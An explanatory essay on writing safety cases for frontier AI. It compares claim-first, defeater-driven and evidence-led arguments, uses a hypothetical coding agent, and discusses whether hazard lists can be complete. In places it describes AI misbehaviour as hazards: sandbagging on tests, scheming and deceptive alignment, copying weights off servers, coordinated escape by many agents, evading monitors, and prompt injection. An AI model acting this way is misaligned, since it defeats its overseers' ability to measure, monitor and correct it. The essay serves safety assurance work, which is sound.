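# Where a Safety Argument for Advanced AI Should Start: Top Claims, Defeaters, Evidence and Multiple Legs

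## Safety cases and the places an argument can start

A safety case is an organised argument that draws on evidence to conclude that a particular system is safe enough for its intended use and setting. Companies in nuclear power, aviation, rail, defence and offshore oil write safety cases to inform major decisions, such as whether to build a plant or start operating it. A reviewer examines the argument, and a regulator or board of directors then decides. The wider term "assurance case" covers the same kind of argument for any critical property, such as security. Since 2024, researchers, governments and AI companies have been adapting the method to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models.

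People who write safety arguments disagree about where to begin. Some begin with the statement they want to establish and break it into smaller ones. Others begin with the reasons that statement could be false, or with the evidence they already have. The choice matters for AI because a model's capabilities are open-ended and some are unexpected, so an argument can fail because nobody listed a particular danger.

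### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "unit testing is complete". The top claim is the one the author wants the whole case to establish. Evidence is the material the case rests on, such as test results, analyses and inspection reports. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the top claim, usually through several layers of subclaims. Context specifies the setting and the meaning of the terms. An assumption is a statement the author takes as true without further support.

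Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that the top claim has to concern an outcome. To make a safety case, a developer that shows it followed a design standard or ran the best available tests must also explain why doing so leaves the risk acceptable. The burden of proof is on the developer, so the reviewer treats the system as unsafe until the developer argues convincingly that it is safe.

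A safety argument can fail because its premises are false or because its conclusion does not follow from them. The international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, quoted in Stroud's *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future* (2026), defines an argument as valid if the truth of all its premises would make its conclusion true, and as sound if it is valid and its premises are in fact true. A reviewer therefore has to check the steps between claims as well as the evidence beneath them. Even perfect test reports are not enough if the claims they support do not establish the claim above.

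Authors usually draw the argument as a diagram, and two notations are common. One is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Its reference is the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), which a working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) maintains. In GSN a claim is called a "goal" and drawn as a rectangle. A parallelogram holds a "strategy", which explains how a goal follows from its subgoals, and a circle holds a "solution", which refers to an item of evidence. An oval marked "A" holds an assumption. Lines with solid arrowheads run from a goal to whatever supports it, and lines with hollow arrowheads attach context and assumptions.

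SCSC's running example is an industrial press. The top goal is that the press is acceptably safe to operate in a named plant. One strategy is to address every identified operating hazard, and another is to comply with every applicable safety standard. The first strategy has a subgoal for each hazard, such as the drive machinery trapping an operator's hands. That hazard is addressed partly by the claim that a safety cage surrounds the belts, which is supported by an inspection report.

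The second notation, Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), comes from the British assurance company Adelard and has fewer kinds of node. According to Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, the author can write context into the claim itself and may leave out the argument node where the step will be obvious to readers. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes Assurance 2.0, a later method that builds on CAE by adding side-claims, defeaters and theories. A side-claim is an extra claim that makes a step valid, for example that the subclaims cover every case. A defeater is a recorded reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. A theory is a reusable template that an author fills in to make part of a particular case.

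SCSC states that GSN only documents the argument an author asserts, and that readers must judge whether the support is adequate. A tidy diagram therefore doesn't prove the argument, but it lets readers see which step to dispute.

### From reactors and oil platforms to AI models

In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins trace the practice of writing safety cases to the nuclear industry of the 1950s. Until the mid-1970s, most British workplaces instead followed detailed rules, which legislators generally wrote after something had gone wrong. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 set goals and left employers to work out how to meet them, so employers needed a way to show that they had.

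Safety cases spread because of the Piper Alpha disaster of 6 July 1988, which killed 167 people and destroyed a major North Sea oil platform. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended them for offshore installations. According to the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the resulting regulations date from November 1992 and took effect on 31 May 1993. Offshore operators have since had to show that they have identified the major accident hazards and reduced the risks to people as far as is reasonably practicable. In 1996 the Ministry of Defence made safety cases an essential part of buying equipment, according to the review of six UK industries in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016). Nuclear site licences still require an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety.

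The theory came later than the practice. In the 1990s researchers at the University of York and at Adelard drew on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on informal argument, and GSN and CAE date from that period. AI developers are borrowing a method that has been used for decades, but there is little evidence that it makes systems safer. Habli and his co-authors, who work on safety cases themselves, found very little systematic empirical research on the question, and much of it consists of literature reviews and practitioners' own reports. Critics have also blamed poor safety cases for encouraging a box-ticking attitude that contributed to accidents.

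They began to borrow it in earnest in 2024. That year the UK's AI Safety Institute, which became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, set up a programme to sketch safety cases for models more advanced than those of the time. AISI noted that two developers had already written the idea into their plans. Anthropic had included "affirmative cases" in its outline of policies for more dangerous models, and Google DeepMind had made a safety case with red-team validation one of its levels of deployment protection. (A red team is a group that tries to break a system's defences.)

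Both commitments appeared in safety frameworks, the company-wide policies in which developers name dangerous capabilities and say what they will do when a model reaches them. A safety case covers only one system, but Buhl, Sett and their co-authors hold that it must also justify the framework. If a company's policy is to release any model below a certain capability threshold, the company has to explain in the safety case why a model below that threshold is safe enough.

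In 2024, AISI judged that nobody could yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those that existed. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues listed open problems as basic as how to specify the top claim and which notation suits frontier AI.

### Agent A, and why a trained model is unusual

A hypothetical company wants to use a coding agent, agent A, internally for six months. A coding agent is an AI model with tools that let it write, run and change software. The company's top claim is that agent A will not cause severe harm through the software it writes. The context for this claim is the six months of internal use.

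The company holds the following evidence:

- capability tests, which measure what agent A can do when it is trying to succeed;
- behaviour tests, which record what agent A does in situations that the testers set up;
- logs of two million sessions, with no severe incident.

This is not yet a safety case. SCSC describes the same situation in other industries as "evidence without argument", where the regulator receives many reports but no explanation of what they are supposed to show. The company also has to decide what counts as severe. In an illustrative sketch, Buhl, Sett and their co-authors set the threshold for unacceptable risk at a one-in-ten-million yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. A company worried about sabotaged code or leaked data would need a different definition, probably one that includes lesser harms.

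Agent A differs from an industrial press in a way that affects every approach to the argument. Engineers build a press from a design, so they know what each part is for, can examine how each part could injure someone, and can compare the finished machine with the drawings. ONR's *Safety cases*, a guide that the Office for Nuclear Regulation published for its inspectors in June 2026, relies on there being such a design. The safety case should ideally develop in step with the design, and it should show how the operator will control each hazard before the risk exists.

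No such design exists for agent A's behaviour. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers until the model's outputs score well, and no specification of the result lets anyone predict what the model will do with a given input. A developer may publish a document about how it wants the model to behave, but the trained model may not behave that way.

Developers find out what a model can do mainly by testing it after training, so the list of hazards, which an engineer would draw up from the design, depends partly on how good the tests are. A test can miss a capability because the testers did not prompt the model well, or because the model deliberately performed below its ability (sandbagging). Better prompts and tools can also make the same model more capable after training, so the sketch by Buhl, Sett and their co-authors includes a margin for a year of such improvements.

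Some of this applies to older systems too, since software contains faults that nobody designed and operators use machines in ways that nobody planned. But agent A could plausibly pass inspection and be found months later to have had a capability its makers never considered, which will not happen with a press.

### Writing order, direction of support and attitude

People arguing about where a safety case should start often conflate three things that can vary separately: the order in which the author writes, the direction in which support flows, and whether the author is trying to confirm or refute the claim.

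Whether to write a safety argument from the top goal down or from the evidence up is a practical choice, and both orders have established procedures. In SCSC's six-step method for working down, the author states a goal, defines its terms, chooses a strategy, defines the basis for that strategy, writes the subgoals that follow from it, and repeats this until evidence can support each goal directly. In SCSC's seven-step method for working up, the author gathers the evidence, writes down what each item directly shows, derives higher claims from those statements, adds the strategies and then the context, checks back down the structure for gaps, and links the argument to a top goal. *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD), allows both orders.

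In practice, authors combine working down from a top claim with working up from the evidence. Those working down often find that the evidence for a low-level claim is missing or does not cover the claim. If they cannot find better evidence, SCSC advises them to determine what the available evidence does support, weaken the claim to fit, and then revise every higher claim that depended on it. Those working up rarely produce a complete case, and usually end by connecting the result to a top claim that the case needed anyway. SCSC recommends working up only for experienced people, because it takes skill to see which claims the evidence can support.

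Wherever the author starts, the evidence in a finished case supports the lowest claims, and those support the claims above them. GSN diagrams can confuse newcomers because the arrows point down, from each claim to its support. If one author starts with the claim about agent A, another starts with the session logs, and they arrive at the same diagram, a reviewer should judge both cases identically, by asking whether the premises are true and whether they are enough to support the conclusion. The starting point can still affect what an author leaves out. An author who starts from the claim may look only for evidence that fits the subclaims already written, while one who starts from the logs may end up with a claim about whatever the company happened to record.

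The most persistent criticism of safety cases concerns the attitude of the people who write them. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) acknowledges that writers arguing for a system are drawn towards favourable readings of the evidence. Habli and his co-authors count this confirmation bias among the credible objections to safety cases. ONR warns its inspectors about cases that reflect a "good news culture", in which the writers assume safety from the outset and explain difficulties away.

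The remedy is to look for reasons why the case might be wrong. An author can attach defeaters to particular steps or write a counter-case, which is a structured argument for the opposite conclusion. SCSC recommends such challenges for any GSN argument, regardless of the order in which it was written. AISI points out that a red team's failure to find problems is good evidence only if there is reason to think the team was capable and had an incentive to succeed. An author who looks for flaws and finds none therefore still needs a positive argument that the search was good enough.

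In top-down work, the author starts from the top claim and decomposes it into subclaims that together are supposed to establish it. For agent A, the author would write down the claim about severe harm and ask what would have to be true for it to hold. The label "top-down" describes the order of writing, and an author can work in this order whether trying to confirm the claim or looking for reasons to doubt it.

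In defeater-driven work, the author starts from reasons to doubt the claim and investigates each one. For agent A, the first reason might be that it could write a security flaw that human reviewers miss. A claim must be stated before anyone can doubt it, so this approach differs from ordinary top-down work mainly in the author's attitude.

In evidence-led work, the author starts from the available evidence and asks what it shows. Here, the author would open the logs of the two million sessions and work out what statement about agent A they can support. This too describes the order in which the author writes the argument, and it doesn't protect against bias, because a hopeful author can read logs selectively.

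A multi-leg argument has several separate lines of support, or legs, for the same claim. The British nuclear industry uses one for complex technology such as software. According to Stroud's slides, one leg covers how well the manufacturer developed the product, the other covers checks by people independent of the manufacturer, and the same technique can't count towards both. Having several legs is a property of the finished argument, so the author can start each leg from the claim, from doubts, or from the evidence.

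## Starting from the top claim

Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, set out the six-step method for working down from a top claim in his 1998 doctoral thesis. According to *The Goal Structuring Notation*, a case study for the REF, the British assessment of university research, engineers in industry needed to present safety reasoning at several levels of detail. The York group therefore combined Toulmin's model of argument with goal-based requirements engineering, in which software designers break a broad goal into smaller ones. Rolls-Royce and British Aerospace were among the first companies to try the result, which became Goal Structuring Notation (GSN).

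### Kelly's six steps

A company could apply Kelly's method to agent A as follows.

1. State the goal. The company writes that agent A will not cause severe harm through the software it writes. SCSC warns authors not to start too low. If the company began with "agent A fails our hacking tests", a reader would never learn why failing those tests makes the agent safe.
2. Fix the terms. The company names the version of the model, the tools it can use, the code it will work on and the six-month period. These definitions also apply to every claim lower down.
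3. Choose a strategy. The author asks why the goal is true and what would convince a reader of it. The company might decide to argue over each way in which agent A's code could do harm.
4. Justify the strategy. The company attaches its list of those ways and explains how it drew the list up. It also records what it takes for granted, for example that an engineer reads every change before customers receive it.
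5. Divide the goal into subgoals. The company writes one claim for each item on the list, such as "agent A will not hide a security flaw in a product". It then goes back to step 1 with each of these claims.
6. Stop at evidence. When a claim is narrow enough for a test report to support it directly, the author cites the relevant part of the report. Some branches reach this point sooner than others.

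SCSC compares a strategy to the note a mathematician writes between two lines of algebra, such as "divide both sides by y". The note helps a reader check the working, but the proof consists of the equations. Similarly, the argument in a goal structure consists of the claims, so an author who has written only the strategy "argue over all hazards" has not yet made an argument.

The lowest claim should describe the evidence rather than the system. If testers gave agent A 500 tasks and found no security flaws in its code, the claim directly above their report should state exactly that. The broader claim that agent A doesn't write security flaws belongs one level up, where a reviewer can see the step from 500 tasks to six months of work and ask what justifies it.

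Step 2 has one exception. An author may leave "safe" undefined in the top goal, because the argument underneath shows what the author means by it. This works for an industrial press. Kelly (2003) observes in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* that most industries have developed their own definitions of acceptable safety over time. AI developers have no shared definition, so agent A's company should define severe harm at the start.

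### Ways to divide a claim

The choice in step 3 determines what the author has to know about the system. In the press example, the author divides by hazard, which requires a list of hazards before the argument begins. The author must also assume that the total risk is acceptable if each individual risk is, although many small risks can add up to a large one.

An author can instead divide the argument by component and claim that the system is safe because subsystems A, B and C are safe. This requires knowing what each part does and how the parts affect one another. A trained model has no parts with specified jobs, so nobody could argue that its "coding part" is safe. The company can still divide the wider system into the agent, the program that monitors it and the engineers who review its work. It must then consider whether these could fail together, for instance because the engineers trust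 the monitor and stop reading carefully.

An author can divide the top claim by life-cycle phase into separate claims about development, deployment and what happens afterwards. The author then needs records from each phase, so someone must have started keeping them early. If agent A's company bought the underlying model from another developer, it may know little about the training data.

Finally, an author can divide the top claim by type of argument. In an outline for a car braking system, Kelly argues that the designers have dealt with the hazards, that the brakes comply with laws and standards, and that they are safer than existing brakes. The compliance claim is useful only if the standards are good, and the comparison requires a baseline. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that frontier AI lacks the established standards from which other industries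 derive safety requirements. Comparing agent A with human programmers would require data on how often the programmers cause severe harm. Kelly adds that engineers usually consider arguments about how a product was developed weaker than arguments about the product itself.

Most authors mix these divisions. Kelly's outline splits the brakes' hazards into existing and new ones, because the author expects to need different evidence for each.

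Authors can also replace a claim with one about something similar, which *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) calls substitution. A developer can't let a model attack a real power grid to see whether it succeeds, so it substitutes a claim about test puzzles and adds a side-claim that the puzzles represent the real task well enough. Most evidence about dangerous capabilities enters a safety case through a step like this.

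### Top-down arguments for frontier AI

*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) set out the first detailed framework for AI safety arguments. Its top claim is that the probability of the AI causing a catastrophe during a stated period is below a threshold, for example 0.1%. The framework divides the argument by hazard and then by component. It is modelled on failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list how each part could fail and what would follow.

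The developer describes the whole system, including the people who run it, and the setting it will operate in. It then replaces "no catastrophe" with specific outcomes to rule out, such as an AI copying its own weights (the numbers that training produces) off the developer's servers. The developer separately supports claims that don't depend on the AI's behaviour, such as the claim that outsiders can't steal the weights. Next, the developer divides the system into subsystems, such as an agent and its monitor, and asks what each could do alone and what several could do together.

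For each subsystem and outcome, the developer chooses among four types of argument:

- In an inability argument, the developer claims that the AI could not cause the outcome in any realistic setting, even without restrictions. A red team lists ways to cause it and designs test tasks that anyone using those ways would have to be able to do. The developer trains the model on the tasks and shows that it still fails.
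- In a control argument, the developer claims that the AI could not cause the outcome given measures such as monitoring. The red team assumes that the AI will use the best available strategy to evade them.
- In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the AI could cause the outcome but would not. It has to show that good behaviour in tests will continue in use, despite new conditions and rare inputs that the testers never tried.
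- In a deference argument, the developer relies on AI advisers that judge the system safe. It must show that they are at least as reliable as human decision-makers and give their honest judgement.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through these types in this order as AI becomes more powerful. They rated sixteen example arguments on how practical they are, how much confidence they could give and how well they would work for very powerful AI. None received full marks on all three.

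They also show how a developer might calculate the total risk. If each of *n* subsystems independently had a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, the overall probability would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 1,000 agents with a 0.1% chance each, that is about 63%. But this formula doesn't account for what the developer would do after catching an agent's attempt. If the developer would shut everything down, a catastrophe happens only if an attempt succeeds before any is caught. Let *s* be the chance that an attempt succeeds and *c* the chance that the developer catches it. If attempts are independent and continue until one succeeds or is caught, the probability of a catastrophe is *s* / (*s* + *c*).

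Suppose that 1% of attempts succeed, the developer catches 49%, and the other half fail unnoticed. The chance that an attempt succeeds before the developer catches one is then 2%. If there is a 5% chance that any agent makes a serious attempt, the overall risk is 0.1%, which just reaches the example threshold. Attempts are not independent, because an AI could learn from failures that nobody noticed, so Clymer and colleagues suggest letting the AI practise before measuring its success rate. The 5% is harder to support, since it depends on what the AI is inclined to do, and they think that strong trustworthiness arguments will probably need fundamental research advances.

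Dividing by subsystem also hides dangers that arise only from subsystems acting together. Many agents could try to escape at once, before the developer could react, or one agent could spread a harmful instruction to the others. The framework therefore ends with a separate assessment of interactions, but testing thousands of agents together is much harder than testing one.

Goemans and colleagues took one type of argument, inability, and worked it out for cyberattacks. Their template leads from a broad claim to a test score:

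1. The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk if the developer deploys it.
2. It poses no unacceptable risk through conventional attacks.
3. It cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" at finding or exploiting weaknesses in critical national infrastructure.
4. It cannot reach the apprentice's level on sets of capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver must break into a system to find a hidden string of text.
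5. It scored below that level in a particular test, and the testers drew out its full ability.

At level 3 the developer writes one claim for each combination of attacker, method and target, and must cover at least the easiest combinations. This assumes that a model that can't help with a simple attack probably can't help with a difficult one. The assumption is less certain for a model than for a person, because a model can fail at something a novice finds easy and still be useful for something harder.

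To support levels 4 and 5, the developer must know how real non-experts and apprentices would score, but volunteers in a study may lack a real attacker's motivation. Testers must also keep improving the prompts, tools and training data until further effort makes little difference. Even then, a foreign government might have better data and get better performance from the same model.

The template also has a branch for new kinds of attack. Nobody can test for these in advance, so the developer promises to monitor for them, revise the safety case if they appear, and take the model offline in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that harm could occur faster than the developer can respond, and that companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. The developer also cannot withdraw an open model that people have already copied.

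Buhl and colleagues also base their sketch on inability, but they divide the claim by "red lines", capabilities the model must not have. Both designs work only while the model fails the tests. Once it passes, the developer needs a control or trustworthiness argument instead.

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) argues that a safety case should start with an ethical argument rather than a model's capabilities. BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded". The ethical argument is that the benefits, the remaining risks and the limits on human autonomy are fairly distributed among everyone affected. Below it is an argument that the whole system, including the people and equipment around the model, is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. Arguments about particular models come last.

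The system argument divides the claim into safety within the conditions the system was built for and safety outside them. It then goes through the hazards, and the author turns each one into requirements. For a satellite that detects wildfires, the hazard that the emergency services miss a fire leads to requirements that the satellite identify 95% of the active fires it images, locate them to within 200 metres and raise the alarm within three hours. The hazard of false alarms leads to a limit based on an existing service, which averages 52 false alarms a month.

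Habli and colleagues argue that claims about dangerous capabilities contain hidden assumptions about society. For example, anyone who claims that a model could help a non-expert build a biological weapon assumes that there is a person who wants to build one and can obtain the materials. Habli and colleagues conclude that the developer should state these assumptions and also look for safeguards outside the model. This approach suits a satellite with one purpose, but the developer of a general-purpose model may not know which systems other companies will build around it, and so cannot complete the safety argument for the whole system alone.

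### The objection from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues, all from York, believe that people who write frontier AI safety cases use the method's name but follow little of its practice. One of the colleagues, Habli, is also the lead author of the BIG argument. They looked at work from AI companies, the UK's AI Security Institute and other researchers, and found that most of it concerns whether to release a finished model. The developer tests the model, finds no serious problem and concludes that it is safe. In other industries, engineers argue that a system is safe because of careful decisions they made from the start. Aircraft makers, for example, test for bird strikes, but they don't call an aircraft safe merely because it passed its tests.

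In established practice, engineers first define the system and its setting, then identify events that could cause harm. They estimate how likely and how severe each harm is. They remove the hazard if they can. Otherwise, they make the harm less likely or less severe until further reduction would cost far more than it was worth. A responsible person then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The engineers keep a log of hazards and continue this work until the system is retired, and the safety case explains and justifies the work. For a model, the work would include decisions made too early for release tests to influence, such as what data to train on and whether to use a design whose reasoning people can't read.

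Advocates of AI safety cases cite the method's record in other industries. That record is no reason to trust an AI safety case if AI developers leave out the techniques those industries use. Feakins and colleagues also warn of box-ticking, which they call "paper safety".

They have narrower complaints as well:

- Clymer and colleagues suggest turning some safety cases into hard standards, but regulators adopted safety cases to get away from fixed rules.
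- Clymer and colleagues also want reviewers to read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Risk cases began as a replacement for safety cases, and the UK Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them.
- Researchers at the AI Security Institute have proposed separate safety cases for stages such as pretraining, which makes it harder to see the system as a whole.
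- In the cyber template, the claim about new kinds of attack rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between.
- None of the AI safety-case papers they list had been through formal peer review.

The three offer their own GSN case, whose top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They divide this goal by hazardous event, using as examples deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only to hide its real aims, and the ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They then divide the control of each event into development, deployment and post-deployment phases.

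The argument about weapons starts from the fact that the training data contains relevant knowledge, which developers can't remove completely. The developer therefore trains the model on human ratings of its answers. Because this is imperfect, the developer also trains the model to reason about safety rules before answering. Someone must then decide whether to accept the side effects, such as a model that flatters its users. The case is an illustration. Its evidence comes from published research rather than from one model's development, so it doesn't show that a developer could complete such an argument.

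Feakins and colleagues' central criticism is accurate, since Clymer and colleagues and Goemans and colleagues both say that they focus on deployment decisions. But the contrast with hazard analysis is too sharp. Clymer and colleagues have the developer list unacceptable outcomes before it considers any test results, and they want auditors to keep checking a safety case after release. Feakins and colleagues also accept that "threat models" in AI research resemble hazardous events. What the two safety case papers lack is mainly coverage of development.

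They are also right about the branch on new kinds of attack. CAE allows an author to omit an argument when the step is obvious, but this step isn't obvious, because a plan to watch for new attacks doesn't show that the model can't enable one.

The comparison with aircraft is limited because a trained model has no design that engineers could use to predict its behaviour. Feakins and colleagues cite work in which OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research used training to reduce scheming from over 10% to under 1%. The researchers could know the size of the reduction only by testing the trained model. A record of careful development would strengthen agent A's safety case, but the company would still depend heavily on tests at the end of development.

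### What an author gains by fixing the claim first

One reason to start from the top claim is that the writer then has to connect each piece of evidence to a stated question. Kelly often found evidence without an argument in the safety cases he reviewed. If agent A's company writes its claims first, it can see that a high score on a mathematics test supports none of them.

This doesn't ensure that the company asks the right questions. Goemans and colleagues note that evaluators under commercial pressure could choose tasks that the model does badly on. And anything strange in the session logs has no place in the argument until someone writes a claim about it.

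Starting at the top also makes gaps visible. In the dispute over new kinds of cyberattack, critics could point to the exact claim that lacked support because Goemans and colleagues had drawn their argument as a diagram. But a diagram shows missing support only for claims that someone has written down, so it doesn't reveal a hazard nobody thought of.

The last reason is that the company can settle what counts as acceptable before it knows the results. Kelly recommends a preliminary safety case before detailed design, an interim one after the initial design and an operational one just before use. The preliminary version gives the regulator an early chance to agree on the approach. He describes a plant at Sellafield, the British nuclear site, whose designers left the safety case until they had a firm proposal. The safety department found serious hazards, and the next design had other serious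 problems. Only the third redesign, which included safety in the design requirements from the start, was acceptable. Kelly says few companies publicise such failures, so it is hard to know how common they are.

For agent A, a preliminary case would set out the claims, tests and pass marks before training begins. Working from the top does not guarantee this, because a company can write the top claim after seeing the results. It can also weaken a claim when the evidence falls short, as SCSC advises. That is honest if the company discloses the change, but it can also be a way to lower the standard. The safeguard is to agree the criterion early with someone outside the company who will notice if it changes.

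### Wording a top claim for a general-purpose model

An argument that a system is safe has to say where and how people will use it. Kelly illustrates this by inviting readers to argue that a house brick is safe without specifying its use. The press does a known job in a named plant, while a general-purpose model has millions of users who can ask it for almost anything. Authors therefore narrow the claim, but each way of narrowing it leaves some questions unanswered.

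| Source | Top claim | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues | The probability of a catastrophe during the deployment period is below a threshold, such as 0.1% | Lesser harms, and how to measure so small a probability |
| Goemans and colleagues | The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk if deployed | Other kinds of risk, and how much risk is acceptable |
| Habli and colleagues | The AI system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life | The operating context, which the author must define for each system |
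| Feakins and colleagues | The frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact | Lesser harms, and how confident the developer must be |

Goemans and colleagues avoided a numerical criterion such as 0.1% because nobody could reliably evaluate numerical risk thresholds for frontier AI, and they thought a number would suggest more rigour than the evidence allows. They admit that "unacceptable" leaves a lot of room for interpretation. In practice, the criteria that a developer can set in advance and then check are lower in the argument, such as the apprentice's score on the puzzles, and someone must still judge whether meeting them makes the risk acceptable.

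Limiting the claim to catastrophes also leaves out smaller harms. Feakins and colleagues reasonably ask whether a model that pursues a wrongly specified goal becomes a hazard only when the damage reaches billions of dollars, though their own top claim is also limited to catastrophic impact. Developers have good reason to deal with the worst outcomes first, but showing that a system won't cause a catastrophe doesn't show that it is safe.

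Agent A's company has an easier task than most because it knows who will use the agent, on what code and for how long. It can therefore write a claim that a single severe incident would refute. If it sold the same model to the public, it would have to choose between a claim about every possible use, which no set of tests could support, and a list of specific harms, which would omit any nobody had thought of.

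## Whether a list of subclaims can be complete when capabilities are open-ended

An author who replaces the top claim with a list of specific harms has to explain why the list contains every harm that matters. Suppose agent A's company shows that the agent won't hide security flaws in products, leak customer data or delete backups. To conclude that agent A won't cause severe harm through its software, the company must also show that the agent has no other way to cause such harm.

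### The side-claim that closes the list

Call the top claim T and the subclaims C1 to Cn. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, treat each step of an argument as an implication:

(S and C1 and C2 and … and Cn) → T

Here, the side-claim S is that the subclaims cover every case. Bloomfield and Rushby give this as a typical use of side-claims in *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (2024). Without S, every subclaim can be true while T is false.

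Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby illustrate this with an electric light. An electrician argues that a new light is OK because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are OK, and adds a side-claim that these are the only cases to consider. A reviewer objects that all three could work today and fail soon afterwards. The electrician has listed the right parts but hasn't said how long the light should last. Until someone answers the objection, the top claim is unsupported but not necessarily false, since the light may well last for years.

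Some divisions are complete by logic. For example, either an engineer reads a given change by agent A before customers receive it or no engineer does, and nothing the company learns about agent A could add a third case. A list of hazards, capabilities or risk pathways (sequences of events by which a model could cause severe harm) is not complete by logic. People draw it up by looking at the system and thinking about it, so a later discovery can always add an item.

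Even short lists can have gaps. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, consider a system with two hazards. Besides the obvious branch for each hazard, the argument needs one for both hazards occurring together, and perhaps another for a hazard that recurs while the system is still handling its first occurrence.

An author can make any division logically complete, but this usually creates a subclaim that is hard to support. For example, Goemans and colleagues' cyber template has one branch for conventional attacks and another for new ones. Every attack fits one of the two, but the uncertainty has moved from the side-claim that the division is complete to the branch for new attacks.

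### How an unlisted remainder affects the total

Suppose that agent A's company lists ten pathways and shows that each has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing severe harm during the six months. The chance that any of them does so is at most the sum, whether or not the pathways are independent:

10 × 1/100,000 = 1/10,000

Now suppose that the pathways nobody listed have a combined chance of 1 in 1,000. The bound on the total becomes:

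1/10,000 + 1/1,000 = 1.1/1,000

The total risk of 1.1 in 1,000 is eleven times the company's figure, and about 91% of it comes from the unlisted pathways. If the company cut the risk from every listed pathway tenfold, the total would fall only to 1.01 in 1,000.

The figure for the remainder is invented, and in practice a company would struggle to estimate it. But a company that reports a total risk of 1 in 10,000 is implicitly claiming that the remainder is negligible by comparison, and careful work on the ten listed pathways is no evidence for that claim.

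The history of aviation suggests that what a list of hazards leaves out can matter most, even when engineers have a full design. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify that the system met its safety requirements. They attribute the accidents to requirements that did not deal with every hazard. For example, in the fatal 737 crashes involving MCAS, an automatic flight-control function, the engineers had not dealt with a fault in a single sensor. They consider hazard analysis one of the hardest and most failure-prone parts of the process.

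Feakins and colleagues observe that it is still unclear which hazardous events a frontier AI developer should identify. Catalogues of AI risks can help, but Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, repeat an earlier warning that catalogues based on little data can seem more complete than they are.

### "Emergent" and "open-ended"

"Emergent" and "open-ended" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably to describe AI capabilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gives the definition of emergence most used in research on language models. An ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it just by extending the trend from the smaller models. Performance stays close to random guessing until models reach a certain size,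 then rises well above it. Size here means the computation used in training or the number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside the model.

The word "emergent" has other meanings. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the media tend to use it for in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its input. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) uses it only for a system that reorganises itself so that a new, often simpler description is enough to predict what it will do. Safety engineers call a property emergent if it arises from how the parts of a system interact, as safety itself does.

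A model's capabilities are open-ended if nobody has a finite list known to contain them all. Wei and colleagues give a reason to think this is true of language models: developers don't explicitly train them on many of the tasks users can set through prompts, so the full range of those tasks is probably unknown.

An ability can have either property without the other. Adding three-digit numbers was emergent in the models that Wei and colleagues studied, but it was an obvious thing to test. Another ability might improve steadily from one model to the next without anyone measuring it. The second case is worse for the side-claim because a sudden jump in a listed ability will show up when the company repeats its test, but the company has no test for an ability missing from the list.

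### Four ways to leave something out

A list of what a model can do, or of the harm it could cause, may be incomplete for several reasons:

- Nobody tested for the ability. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, mention prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model will read. They say that such behaviours appear only when people test a model in conditions like those of real use.
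- Testers looked for the ability but failed to draw it out. Ziosi and colleagues point out that testers may allow a model less computing time, fewer attempts or worse tools than its later users will have.
- Someone finds a new use for the model or gives it new tools after release. Agent A's company might connect it to the system that installs software on customers' machines. Lee and colleagues add that companies often build on another developer's model, which may change without notice.
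- Several models or people together do what none of them could do alone. One instance of agent A might write harmless-looking code that becomes dangerous when combined with another instance's code.

Testers can also misjudge which techniques are worth trying. Wei and colleagues report that chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before answering, beat ordinary prompting only in models of roughly 100 billion parameters. Anyone who had tried it on a small model would have concluded it was useless.

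Combinations also cause problems in ordinary engineering. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, describe a day when ferries in Washington state came to a standstill. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. When the ferries moved, the devices disabled the rental cars on board, and nobody could drive them ashore. Every car and ferry had worked as its makers intended, so someone who examined them separately would have found nothing wrong.

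Different omissions need different remedies. More varied tests may reveal an ability that nobody had looked for, but they can't cover a tool that the company will add next year. A statement that the company "tested the model thoroughly" therefore supports only part of the side-claim.

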